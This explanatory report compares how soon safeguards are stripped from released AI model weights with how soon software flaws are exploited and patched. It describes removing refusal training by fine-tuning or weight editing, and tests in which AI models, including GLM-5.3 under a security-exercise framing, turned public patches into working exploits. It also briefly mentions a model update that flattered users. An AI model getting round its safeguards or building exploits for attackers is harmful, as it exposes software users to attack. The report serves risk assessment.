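# How quickly safeguards on released AI model weights are removed, compared with how quickly software flaws are exploited and patched

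## What is being timed in models and in software

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai have all published such models. Developers commonly train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, but that training is stored in the parameters they release, so a person with some skill and hardware can undo it. How soon after a release someone does this, and how soon someone then uses the altered model to cause harm, affect how developers should release such models and what anyone can still do afterwards.

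Computer security has a longer record of a similar problem. When a software flaw becomes public, attackers start working on ways to exploit it while the owners of affected machines start installing the fix. Researchers have tried to time both processes since at least 2000. Their figures are the natural comparison for open-weight models, but they are easy to misuse because researchers use similar names for intervals that start and stop at different events.

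### Weights, and the safeguards that travel with them

A model's weights are the parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. Anyone with the file of weights and a comparatively short program to run it has the model, but may not have the hardware to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release from access. It estimates that the processors needed to run that Llama model cost at least $200,000, while much smaller models run on a personal computer. Most models with released weights are not "open source" in the usual sense, because developers withhold the training data and code, according to the *International AI Safety Report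 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

In this report, a safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One kind is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on human demonstrations and ratings, which makes answers people approve of more likely. The model learns, among other things, to decline certain requests. This training changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate component.

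Filters, by contrast, are separate programs that check the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. They run on the computers of whoever hosts the model. A host can also watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, and restored the earlier version.

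A person who downloads a model's weights gets its refusal training but not the host's filters. Users decide whether to run any filter the developer publishes alongside the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

Safeguard removal means altering a released model's weights to produce a copy that no longer refuses requests. People generally do this either by training the model further, so that it learns to comply, or by editing the weights directly.

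Removing a model's safeguards differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks an unaltered model into answering. Jailbreaks also work on hosted models, where the host can respond to them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that removal lasts and every copy of the modified model inherits it, so one person's work can serve a great many users. Removal does not by itself teach the model anything new, so a model that never learned a dangerous subject will answer questions about it willingly but badly. Tse and colleagues also note that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

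A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not people who have already saved the file. Much of the interest in timing therefore concerns the period before release. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, to more people or to more of the model, instead of all at once. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model skilled at finding software flaws, to chosen partners. How much such a delay achieves depends on substitutes, meaning other models or routes that give an actor a comparable capability. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what substitutes already allow. The *International AI Safety Report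 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. In the orderly case, its life runs as follows:

1. Somebody discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the software. By custom the finder then keeps quiet for a fixed period, commonly 90 days.
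3. The vendor writes and releases a patch.
4. A CVE record appears, the entry in a public catalogue that identifies the vulnerability by number.
5. Somebody writes an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw.
6. An attacker uses an exploit against a real target.
7. The owners of affected machines install the patch, some at once and some much later.

Real cases often depart from this order. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, treats the steps as separate events. A vendor sometimes fixes a flaw silently, so machines have the patch before the public hears of the problem. A vendor that runs the software for its customers, as with most web services, can install the fix itself, but customers who install the software on their own machines have to learn of the fix and apply it. Hosted and downloaded models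 differ in much the same way.

CERT/CC also distinguishes public exploits from observed attacks. An exploit becomes public when somebody describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. An observed attack requires evidence that somebody used the flaw against a target. Either can occur without the other, because attackers don't use every exploit that researchers publish, and they keep some working exploits secret.

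Confusing published exploits with attacks badly distorts the figures. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) report in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* that published exploits were labelled as attacks in one of their own data feeds. These entries supplied 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. After they reclassified the entries, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

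Most attack dates come from KEV catalogues, which are lists of vulnerabilities known to have been attacked. The US agency CISA keeps one and the security firm VulnCheck keeps another. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so the listing date shows only that attacks had begun by then. It normally falls after the attack, sometimes by years.

A vulnerability is called a zero-day if it is attacked before a patch exists and an N-day if it is attacked after the patch is public. Some writers call any flaw unknown to its vendor a zero-day, attacked or not. The same flaw can be both a zero-day and an N-day. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches shipped in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The N-day attackers matter most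 for a comparison with models because, like people who remove a model's safeguards, they start from something a developer has published.

### The events on each clock

| | Software flaw | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Disclosure: the patch or the CVE record becomes public | Release: the weights become public |
| Working method | First exploit | First working modified model |
| Harm | First known attack | First documented misuse |
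| Spread | Patch adoption: owners install the fix | Wide copying: users download and repost modified models |

Time to removal is the time from the release of a model's weights to the first working modified model. Time to misuse is the time from the same release to the first documented harmful use. Removal resembles a working software exploit because it shows that the protection can fail, though nobody has yet been harmed through it. Comparing time to removal with the time to a first attack on software would make model safeguards seem to fail faster, but only because removal comes at an earlier stage than an attack. The time to a first public exploit is a fairer comparison.

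"Time to exploit" usually means the time from a stated starting event to the first known attack, not to the first exploit, and it is negative if the attack came first. The starting event varies. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, counts from the patch, whereas *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI's part in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, counts from the CVE record. "Disclosure" can also be ambiguous. A draft guideline on the website of NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, uses the word for telling any party not believed to know about the flaw already, so one flaw can be disclosed several times. The release of model weights is easier to date, though some people may get them sooner through a leak or early access.

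The entries for spread measure opposite changes, since patch adoption counts machines that have become safer and wide copying counts models that have lost a protection. A developer can publish a corrected model, but old copies still work, and downstream users choose whether to adopt the new one.

The dates for models are also incomplete. The date a modified model appears on a public site is visible, but there is no public date for a copy that someone modifies and keeps private, and the original developer cannot observe how that copy is used. The first documented misuse may therefore come well after the first actual misuse.

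### How to read the averages

The mean is the sum of all the intervals divided by their number, and the median is the middle interval when they are sorted by length. The two can differ widely for the same data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of public exploits in which the median time to publication was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. Most exploits in such a set appear quickly, but a minority take months or years and raise the mean without changing the median.

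Negative intervals make the mean even harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days and concludes that attacks routinely begin before a patch. The mean alone doesn't show this, because a few attacks that began months before a patch could make it negative even if most began afterward. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid the problem by reporting separate medians for positive and negative intervals.

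A survival curve shows the share of cases in which an event has not yet happened, plotted against time. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of the core of the Linux operating system, the event is a fix, and S(t) is the probability that a flaw is still unfixed at time t. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dₖ/nₖ), over all event times tₖ up to t,

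where dₖ is the number of flaws fixed at time tₖ and nₖ the number still open and under observation just before it. If 10 flaws are open and 2 get fixed, the curve falls to 80%; if 2 of the remaining 8 then get fixed, it falls to 80% × 75%, or 60%. Cases that have not reached the event when the study ends, which statisticians call right-censored, still count in nₖ for as long as anyone was watching them. The median survival time is the point at which the curve first drops to 50%, as *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, explains. A patch-adoption curve is the same picture turned upside down. It shows the share of affected machines that have installed a fix, against the time since its release.

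A half-life is the time it takes for half of what remains to disappear. If owners patch the same share of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, half are left after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The actual rate may vary. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement in which automatic updates reached half the vulnerable machines in 27 days, but it is not safe to infer from that alone that three quarters had the fix after 54 days.

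The last difficulty is late-arriving data, which makes attacks on recent flaws look fast because the slow ones have not happened yet. Suppose that four flaws become public on the first day of every month, and that attackers always exploit them after 2, 10, 100 and 300 days. An analyst looking back on 31 December finds all four attacks on January's flaws, with a mean of 103 days and a median of 55. For December's flaws, only the attacks at 2 and 10 days have happened, so the mean and median are both 6 days. Attackers seem to have become many times faster over the year, although their speed did not change.

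A survival curve corrects the error if the analyst also knows about the flaws that nobody has attacked so far. The curves for January and December are then both at 50% 30 days after disclosure. A catalogue of attacked flaws leaves out the unattacked ones. The alternative is to give every case the same window. Lbath and colleagues count flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, and exclude records with less than 104 days of follow-up. In the invented example, that rule gives 6 days for both January and September, but it ignores the attacks at 100 and 300 days.

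Comparisons between models should also account for how long each has been public. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, so there have been almost two years for reports of misuse to appear. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so any misuse that takes six months to become known could not yet have been reported.

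## Records of how soon disclosed software flaws are attacked

Several organisations measure how soon attackers use a disclosed flaw. Mandiant's average fell from two months in 2018 to below zero in 2024, while a study of CISA's catalogue found no change since 2022. Both results can be correct, because the two measures start from different events, cover different flaws and summarise the data differently.

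### Mandiant's average

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack, so a negative number means the attack came first. Help Net Security reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. The 2023 mean of 5 days comes from a sample of 138 exploited flaws that became public that year. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that 97 of these (70%) were zero-days. Mandiant's analysts called their figures conservative because organisations rarely publish the date of a first attack, and some give only the month or quarter.

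AI can explain little of this decline. Lbath and colleagues note that the mean had already dropped to 5 days before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Based on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, Google Cloud does not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI.

One early attack can make such a mean negative. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, and four others 1, 3, 5 and 11 days after theirs. The mean is −8 days, close to Mandiant's estimate for 2025, but the median is 3 days after the patch.

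The mean can fall even when attackers who work from patches slow down. Suppose that a year later the four attacks after the patch take twice as long, at 2, 6, 10 and 22 days, and the zero-day attack begins 100 days before the patch. The mean falls by four days to −12 days, so attackers appear to have become faster.

Only the four N-day attacks are comparable with safeguard removal, but Mandiant's mean combines N-day and zero-day attacks. Zero-days make up a large part of Mandiant's casework, and the three flaws it saw attackers use most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

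Attacks on a flaw often increase after the first one, and a series of first-attack dates does not show that increase. After SAP patched its flaw in April 2025, several suspected espionage groups started using it too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

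### Series that start at publication

VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. For each period, it includes every flaw it added to its KEV catalogue, however old the flaw was. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 28.93% of the flaws added in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE record was published. The share fell to 23.43% for the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026, but the median time to attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

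VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, breaks down the 495 flaws by interval:

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No record published yet | 2 | 0.4% |
| Less than a day | 114 | 23.0% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 148 | 29.9% |

The median lies in the broad group between one month and one year, so 80 days is not a typical interval. Nearly a quarter of the flaws were attacked immediately, and almost a third had been public for more than a year before anyone reported an attack.

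The median fell even though the share of immediate attacks also fell, so the share of flaws first attacked between 1 and 80 days after the record must have grown by at least five percentage points. This is some evidence that N-day attacks became faster. But the change disappears when Garrity sorts the flaws by the date of their CVE record. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 entered the catalogue within 31 days, close to the counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

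Other series measure the time until CISA lists a flaw. Rapid7, another security firm, reported that the median time from a flaw's publication to its CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to 5. Lbath and colleagues examined a longer period and found no such decline. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record, also with no trend. Rapid7's fall of 3.5 days is only slightly larger than the variation between years in the Lbath series, so it may be ordinary variation.

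The 90-day limit can hide some kinds of acceleration. If attackers start exploiting a group of flaws after 60 days instead of 120, those flaws enter the sample for the first time and raise its median. Counting the flaws attacked within a fixed period avoids this problem, so VulnCheck's steady count of about 200 within 31 days helps support the finding that little has changed.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reports the steepest fall in time to exploit. The median was near 550 days for flaws published from 2019 to 2021, at every level of severity, and between 3 and 11 days for flaws published from 2024 to 2026. A curve fitted to the yearly medians reaches one day in 2026 and one hour in 2030.

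These data stop on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published in 2026 could show an interval of at most 181 days. The missing later attacks probably account for part of the fall, and the fitted curve's forecast would have the same error. One of the paper's two datasets also relies on the dates of published exploits, which can come before any attack.

### Why the series disagree

| Series | Start | End | Flaws included | Result |
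|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Attacked flaws, including zero-days | Mean: 63 days (2018), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimate) |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Earliest evidence of attack | All flaws newly added to its catalogue | Median: 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median: from 8.5 days to 5 |
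| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing | Flaws listed within 90 days | Median: 2 to 5 days every year, 2022–2026 |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Publication | Exploitation date or published exploit | Exploited flaws, by year of publication | Median: near 550 days (2019–2021), 3 to 11 (2024–2026) |

The time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first attack can be positive or negative depending on which event it is counted from. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 attacked flaws whose first recorded patch came after disclosure, by a median of 13.3 days. If a flaw is attacked 5 days after disclosure and patched 13 days after disclosure, the interval is 5 days counted from disclosure and minus 8 days counted from the patch.

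The end dates are even less reliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws from public sources. In 2,401 cases, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 were first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to record attacks. Catalogues also add old flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue launched, though attackers had started using many of them long before.

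Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such bulk entries and found 2,389 flaws for which evidence of an attack appeared after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days. Lbath and colleagues' median of 2 to 5 days also depends on listing dates. The main difference is that they excluded every flaw listed after day 90, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy kept flaws that were added to a catalogue years later.

Counts of flaws attacked before disclosure are especially easy to get wrong. One catalogue had filled in 375 of its listing dates with the exact moment the CVE record appeared. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treated these as genuine dates, 157 flaws seemed to have been attacked before disclosure, most by a fraction of a second. When they excluded those dates, the count fell to 69.

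The contents of each catalogue also depend on who looks for attacks and reports them. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet and saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against them. CISA, whose catalogue serves US federal agencies, had listed only 12 of the 61. VulnCheck's catalogue leans towards website software. A third of its additions in the first half of 2026 were flaws in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Patchstack, which specialises in such plugins, was the first to report attacks on 70 flaws. If a few more such specialists published what they see, the timing figures could shift even if attackers behaved no differently.

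Published exploits, the closest counterpart to the first modified version of a released AI model, show no acceleration either. Lbath and colleagues found that public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median is 610 days, but their exploit dates come from one public archive and from posts on messaging channels, so their data omit code that appeared earlier elsewhere.

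On this evidence, attackers working from published information were already exploiting some flaws within days in 2022, and they have not clearly become faster since.

### How few flaws attackers use

All these intervals are for flaws that somebody attacked, which are a small minority of disclosed flaws. Garrity divides the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in each half-year by the number of CVE records published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It is only a rough guide, since many of the newly listed flaws have CVE records from earlier periods. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had evidence of attacks on 3,690 flaws with CVE numbers, in a database of 418,263 CVE records, which is a similarly small share (0.9%).

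The true share of flaws attacked must be higher, because nobody observes every attack. Even so, a survival curve for all recorded flaws, which tracks the share not yet attacked, would level off far above 50%, so it would have no median. A median of 5 days to attack describes only the flaws that attackers picked, and does not mean that a newly published flaw has an even chance of being attacked within a week.

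More flaws have exploit code than are known to have been attacked. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Householder and colleagues that found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%.

Garrity's ratio fell recently mostly because the number of CVE records grew. VulnCheck added 10% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while the number of new CVE records grew by 45%. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of flaws known to be attacked may catch up, since evidence of an attack often surfaces months or years later. Or attackers may have little use for most of the new flaws.

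So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws that AI tools discovered. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws credited to such tools and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%, almost the same as the share for flaws in general. Many of these flaws are recent, so the figure could still rise.

### Exploits that AI builds from patches

A patch shows which part of a program the vendor changed, so a skilled person can use the patch to find the flaw. This used to be slow. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

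*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of how far its models could shorten that work. The first experiment used 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Each model received the published code changes and versions of the software from before and after the fix. It had three attempts at each flaw, without internet access or Mozilla's confidential bug reports.

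The researchers first checked whether a model could trigger each flaw on demand, by making the unpatched version crash while the patched one kept running. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, did this for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. A full exploit had to read a secret from a file the software should not have been able to reach, and had to fail on the patched version. Mythos Preview built eight such exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour.

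Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, two other models built one each, and the rest built none.

The second experiment covered 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model completed an exploit. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

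The reported times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an average attempt would be slower. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript component, and a real attack on a browser has to get past further layers of protection. The Windows exploits are useful only to an attacker who already has an account on the machine.

The research group Epoch AI later tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, against the complete Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, which covered each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. To succeed, the model had to produce a web page that read a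 file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker.

It succeeded against all six versions. The limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 preparing the environment and running earlier trials.

The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a separate, undisclosed flaw as well as on published fixes. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October, and they expect the patch to make similar attacks harder. About $100,000 of computing spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack.

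GLM-5.3 never refused during these tests, which the researchers had described as a security exercise, and no company hosting it intervened. The researchers did not have to remove the model's safeguards, so the time it takes to remove safeguards may not delay attackers in this kind of misuse.

### Why the attack records may not show this yet

Part of the answer is that most of the records describe a period in which few attackers could have used GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview. Garrity's figures end in June 2026, and Lbath and colleagues' series covers CVE records published up to mid-July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Mythos Preview was available only to chosen partners.

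The measurements are also too coarse to show a change of a few hours. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that in 74% of their intervals between attack and patch, at least one of the two dates was known only to the day. The median delay in CISA's catalogue is only 2 to 5 days, which includes the time CISA takes to confirm an attack and list the flaw. If attackers needed 12 hours instead of two days to build an exploit, that median might not visibly change.

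Some faster attacks could also be misclassified as zero-days. Mozilla's fixes for the 18 flaws in Anthropic's test had been visible in its public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Someone who built an exploit from such a fix could attack before the update came out. Mandiant counts from the patch, so if it took the update's release as the starting date, it would count this attack as a zero-day even though the attacker had worked from published code.

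Whether faster exploit-building will lead to faster attacks depends on what was holding attackers back. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. But they argue that the main limit was historically a shortage of expertise in building exploits, and that a lone operator could now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Garrity thinks that AI has had a real but modest effect on attacks so far, and that the warnings go beyond the evidence. His data support that judgement for the first half of 2026, but they are poor evidence about the period since August, in which anyone has been able to download a model that can do much of this work.

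Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat attack times. Defenders may have handled a larger number of more serious flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. Public records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Investigators have documented attackers using AI agents, but no source has yet attributed a measurable share of break-ins to them.

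The effect may also appear first in the number of victims, which none of these series measures. Each flaw has only one first attack, and skilled groups may have been carrying it out within days long before AI could help. If cheap models let many less skilled people attack the same flaw in the following week, the number of victims could rise sharply while the time to first attack stayed the same. The number would then depend largely on how many machines still lacked the patch.

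## Records of how soon fixes reach the machines that need them

A machine remains vulnerable to a known flaw until the vendor writes a patch and the machine's owner installs it. Vendors working to a deadline typically take three to four months to release a patch, and that has hardly changed in ten years. Installation times vary much more, from days on some machines to more than a year on others.

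### From report to patch

The security firm Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative passes reports of flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix, and publishes the dates of the report and the release. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are all a little under the limit, so the deadline may determine how quickly vendors release fixes.

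The latest quarter in the sample has a median of 148 days, the highest in the series. The high median could be an early sign that vendors are overloaded, or it could be chance, since the quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

Google's Chrome browser gets fixes sooner. Its developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When an AI system was credited with finding the flaw, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may differ from the rest in severity or quality, so the gap does not show that AI made fixing faster.

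These medians cover only flaws that somebody fixed. Lbath and colleagues also collected the share of reports that ever led to a fix, which depends heavily on how the reports reach the people who own the code:

| Source of the reports | How they reach the code's owner | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, an automatic testing service | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
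| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, a Google research team | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, a programme using AI | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI testing firm | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
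| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

AI alone does not explain the low shares for bulk reports, since syzbot's figure covers 2019 to 2023 and does not involve language models. Some of the shares will rise as maintainers work through recent reports. The programmes also differ in the software they examine and in how many of their reports are valid, so the route alone may not explain the gap. If the finder publishes the details of an unfixed flaw after the customary 90 days, attackers learn of it while owners still have no fix to install.

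Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and their response times vary widely. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of JavaScript packages in which the median fix came 11 days after the report. In a similar study of Python packages, the median delay was two months, and maintainers fixed 41% of the flaws only after they were publicly known.

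Sridharkumar and colleagues then examined 94 flaws that entered the US vulnerability database at least a year after the first trace of the problem appeared in a project's files. The median time to a patch was 9 days, while the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The way they chose the flaws explains the long wait for disclosure but not the short wait for a patch, which shows that a fix can exist long before most users have any reason to look for it. For 22 of the 94 flaws, the researchers could find no patch.

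### From patch to installation

The most widely quoted figures on installing fixes come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose data end in late 2025. Software flaws had become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches in which investigators knew the route. Organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fully remediate a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11.

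Verizon's report also includes a survival curve, based on data from the security firm Qualys, that seems more encouraging. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives the full version, based on 527 million records from the year to October 2025. By the end of that period, owners had closed 91% of them.

Both 26% and 91% can be right because they measure different things. Each Qualys record is one flaw on one machine. Verizon appears to count each flaw once per organisation, and to call it fully remediated only when the organisation has patched every affected machine. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have a 0.91¹⁴, or about 27%, chance of patching them all. Real machines are not independent, because one decision often covers many of them, but if many organisations each leave a few machines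 unpatched, the share of flaws fully remediated can still be low when most machines are patched.

The 43-day median most likely covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they finished only 26%, fewer than half were fixed, and a simple median over all the flaws would not exist. CyberScoop quotes the full report as measuring the time for a flaw "to be fully patched by detection", which probably means the count starts when a scan first finds the flaw.

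| Figure | What is counted | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, share remediated | Apparently each listed flaw in each organisation | None | 26% |
| Verizon, median | Probably only flaws fixed on every machine | Probably first detection | 43 days |
| Qualys, survival curve | Each listed flaw on each machine | CISA listing | 68% open at day 7, 35% at day 28 |
| Qualys, median | The same, but only if closed | First detection | 9 days |

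The share of Qualys records still open after 28 days fell from 45% in the year to October 2022 to 35% and then 27% in the next two years, before rising to 35% in the latest year. Qualys attributes the rise to the volume of work, which grew by 78% in the latest year. It argues that owners did not slow down, because the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. But that median excludes machines still waiting for a fix, so it could stay at 9 days even if many more machines waited for months. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends as the remedy.

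*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relays Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human approval. The first week fits that idea, since 60% to 71% of records were still open after seven days in each of the four years. The rest of the first month fits less well, because the share still open after 28 days fell substantially before rising again.

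The figures for later months are less certain than those for the first month. In its main analysis, which uses calendar years, Qualys puts the share still open after 90 days at 12%. The November-to-October data it prepared for Verizon give 21% after 91 days. Qualys expects the two sets to differ slightly because they cover different months, but 21% is nearly twice 12%. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports a higher share, with more than half of affected machines unfixed in nearly every category of product. Its averages for each category give little-used software as much weight as Windows, which may explain some of the difference.

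These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to use, which owners have the most reason to fix. Across all flaws, Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* found 73% still present 30 days after the first scan and about 54% after 120 days. The study counts by organisation and leaves out flaws that an organisation never fixed, so the real shares are higher.

### Automatic updates and slow machines

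Silent updates, which install without asking the user, took 27 days to reach half the vulnerable machines, according to measurements on 8.4 million machines cited by Lbath and colleagues. Updates that users installed by hand took 41 days. The 14-day difference is smaller than one might expect from removing the user's decision. The research dates from 2009 and 2015, and automatic updating has spread since, so the times may be different now.

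Companies often test updates before installing them. In a 2019 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, patches for programs on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of those computers. Automation helps when a program relies on other people's code. Software projects accepted 65% of the security updates that an automatic service proposed, and only 3% of the updates broke the program's build. But most projects in another study kept outdated components.

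Qualys traced one older case in detail. Follina was a flaw in Windows that became public in 2022, and attackers had been using it for about 30 days by then. More than 6,000 organisations in the Qualys data had it, with an average of about 400 vulnerable machines each. The average organisation's progress looked like this:

| Days after disclosure | Share of machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 7 | 79% |
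| 14 | 57% |
| 23 | 42% |
| 55 | about 22% |
| 91 | about 16% |
| 364 | about 4% |

Qualys measures exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed vulnerable, which gives about 33,000 machine-days for the average organisation. The 30 days before disclosure account for 36% of the total, the first 23 days afterwards for 19%, and the long tail after that for 44%. The measure treats every day as equally dangerous, although attacks can surge once a flaw is public. A typical machine's patch date is a poor guide to total exposure, because most machines were safe by day 23 but more exposure came after that day than in the 23 days before it.

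Some equipment takes far longer to fix. Owners took an average of 263 days to close a 2023 flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco network devices. The median was 232 days, so long delays were typical. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit for building Java programs, the average was more than five times the median because a minority of fixes took much longer than the rest. Qualys attributes such delays to forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office network, old systems that are hard to change and machines with no clear owner.

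Qualys also compared 52 prominent flaws and found that for 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to exploit the flaw. The attack date is that of the first attack on anyone, so an organisation that patches later may still do so before it is attacked itself.

### How many machines are exposed when attacks begin

A simple model helps to connect patching times with attack times. If the half-life h stays constant, the share of machines still unpatched after t days is

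S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the share of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, 92% of machines are still unpatched on day 5 and 64% on day 28. Nearly every machine would therefore still be vulnerable to attackers who need five days to start.

The choice of 43 days borrows Verizon's median, which is a doubtful use of it. That median seems to describe how long an organisation takes to reach its last machine, whereas a half-life describes how long it takes to patch half of them. The measured curves show the effect:

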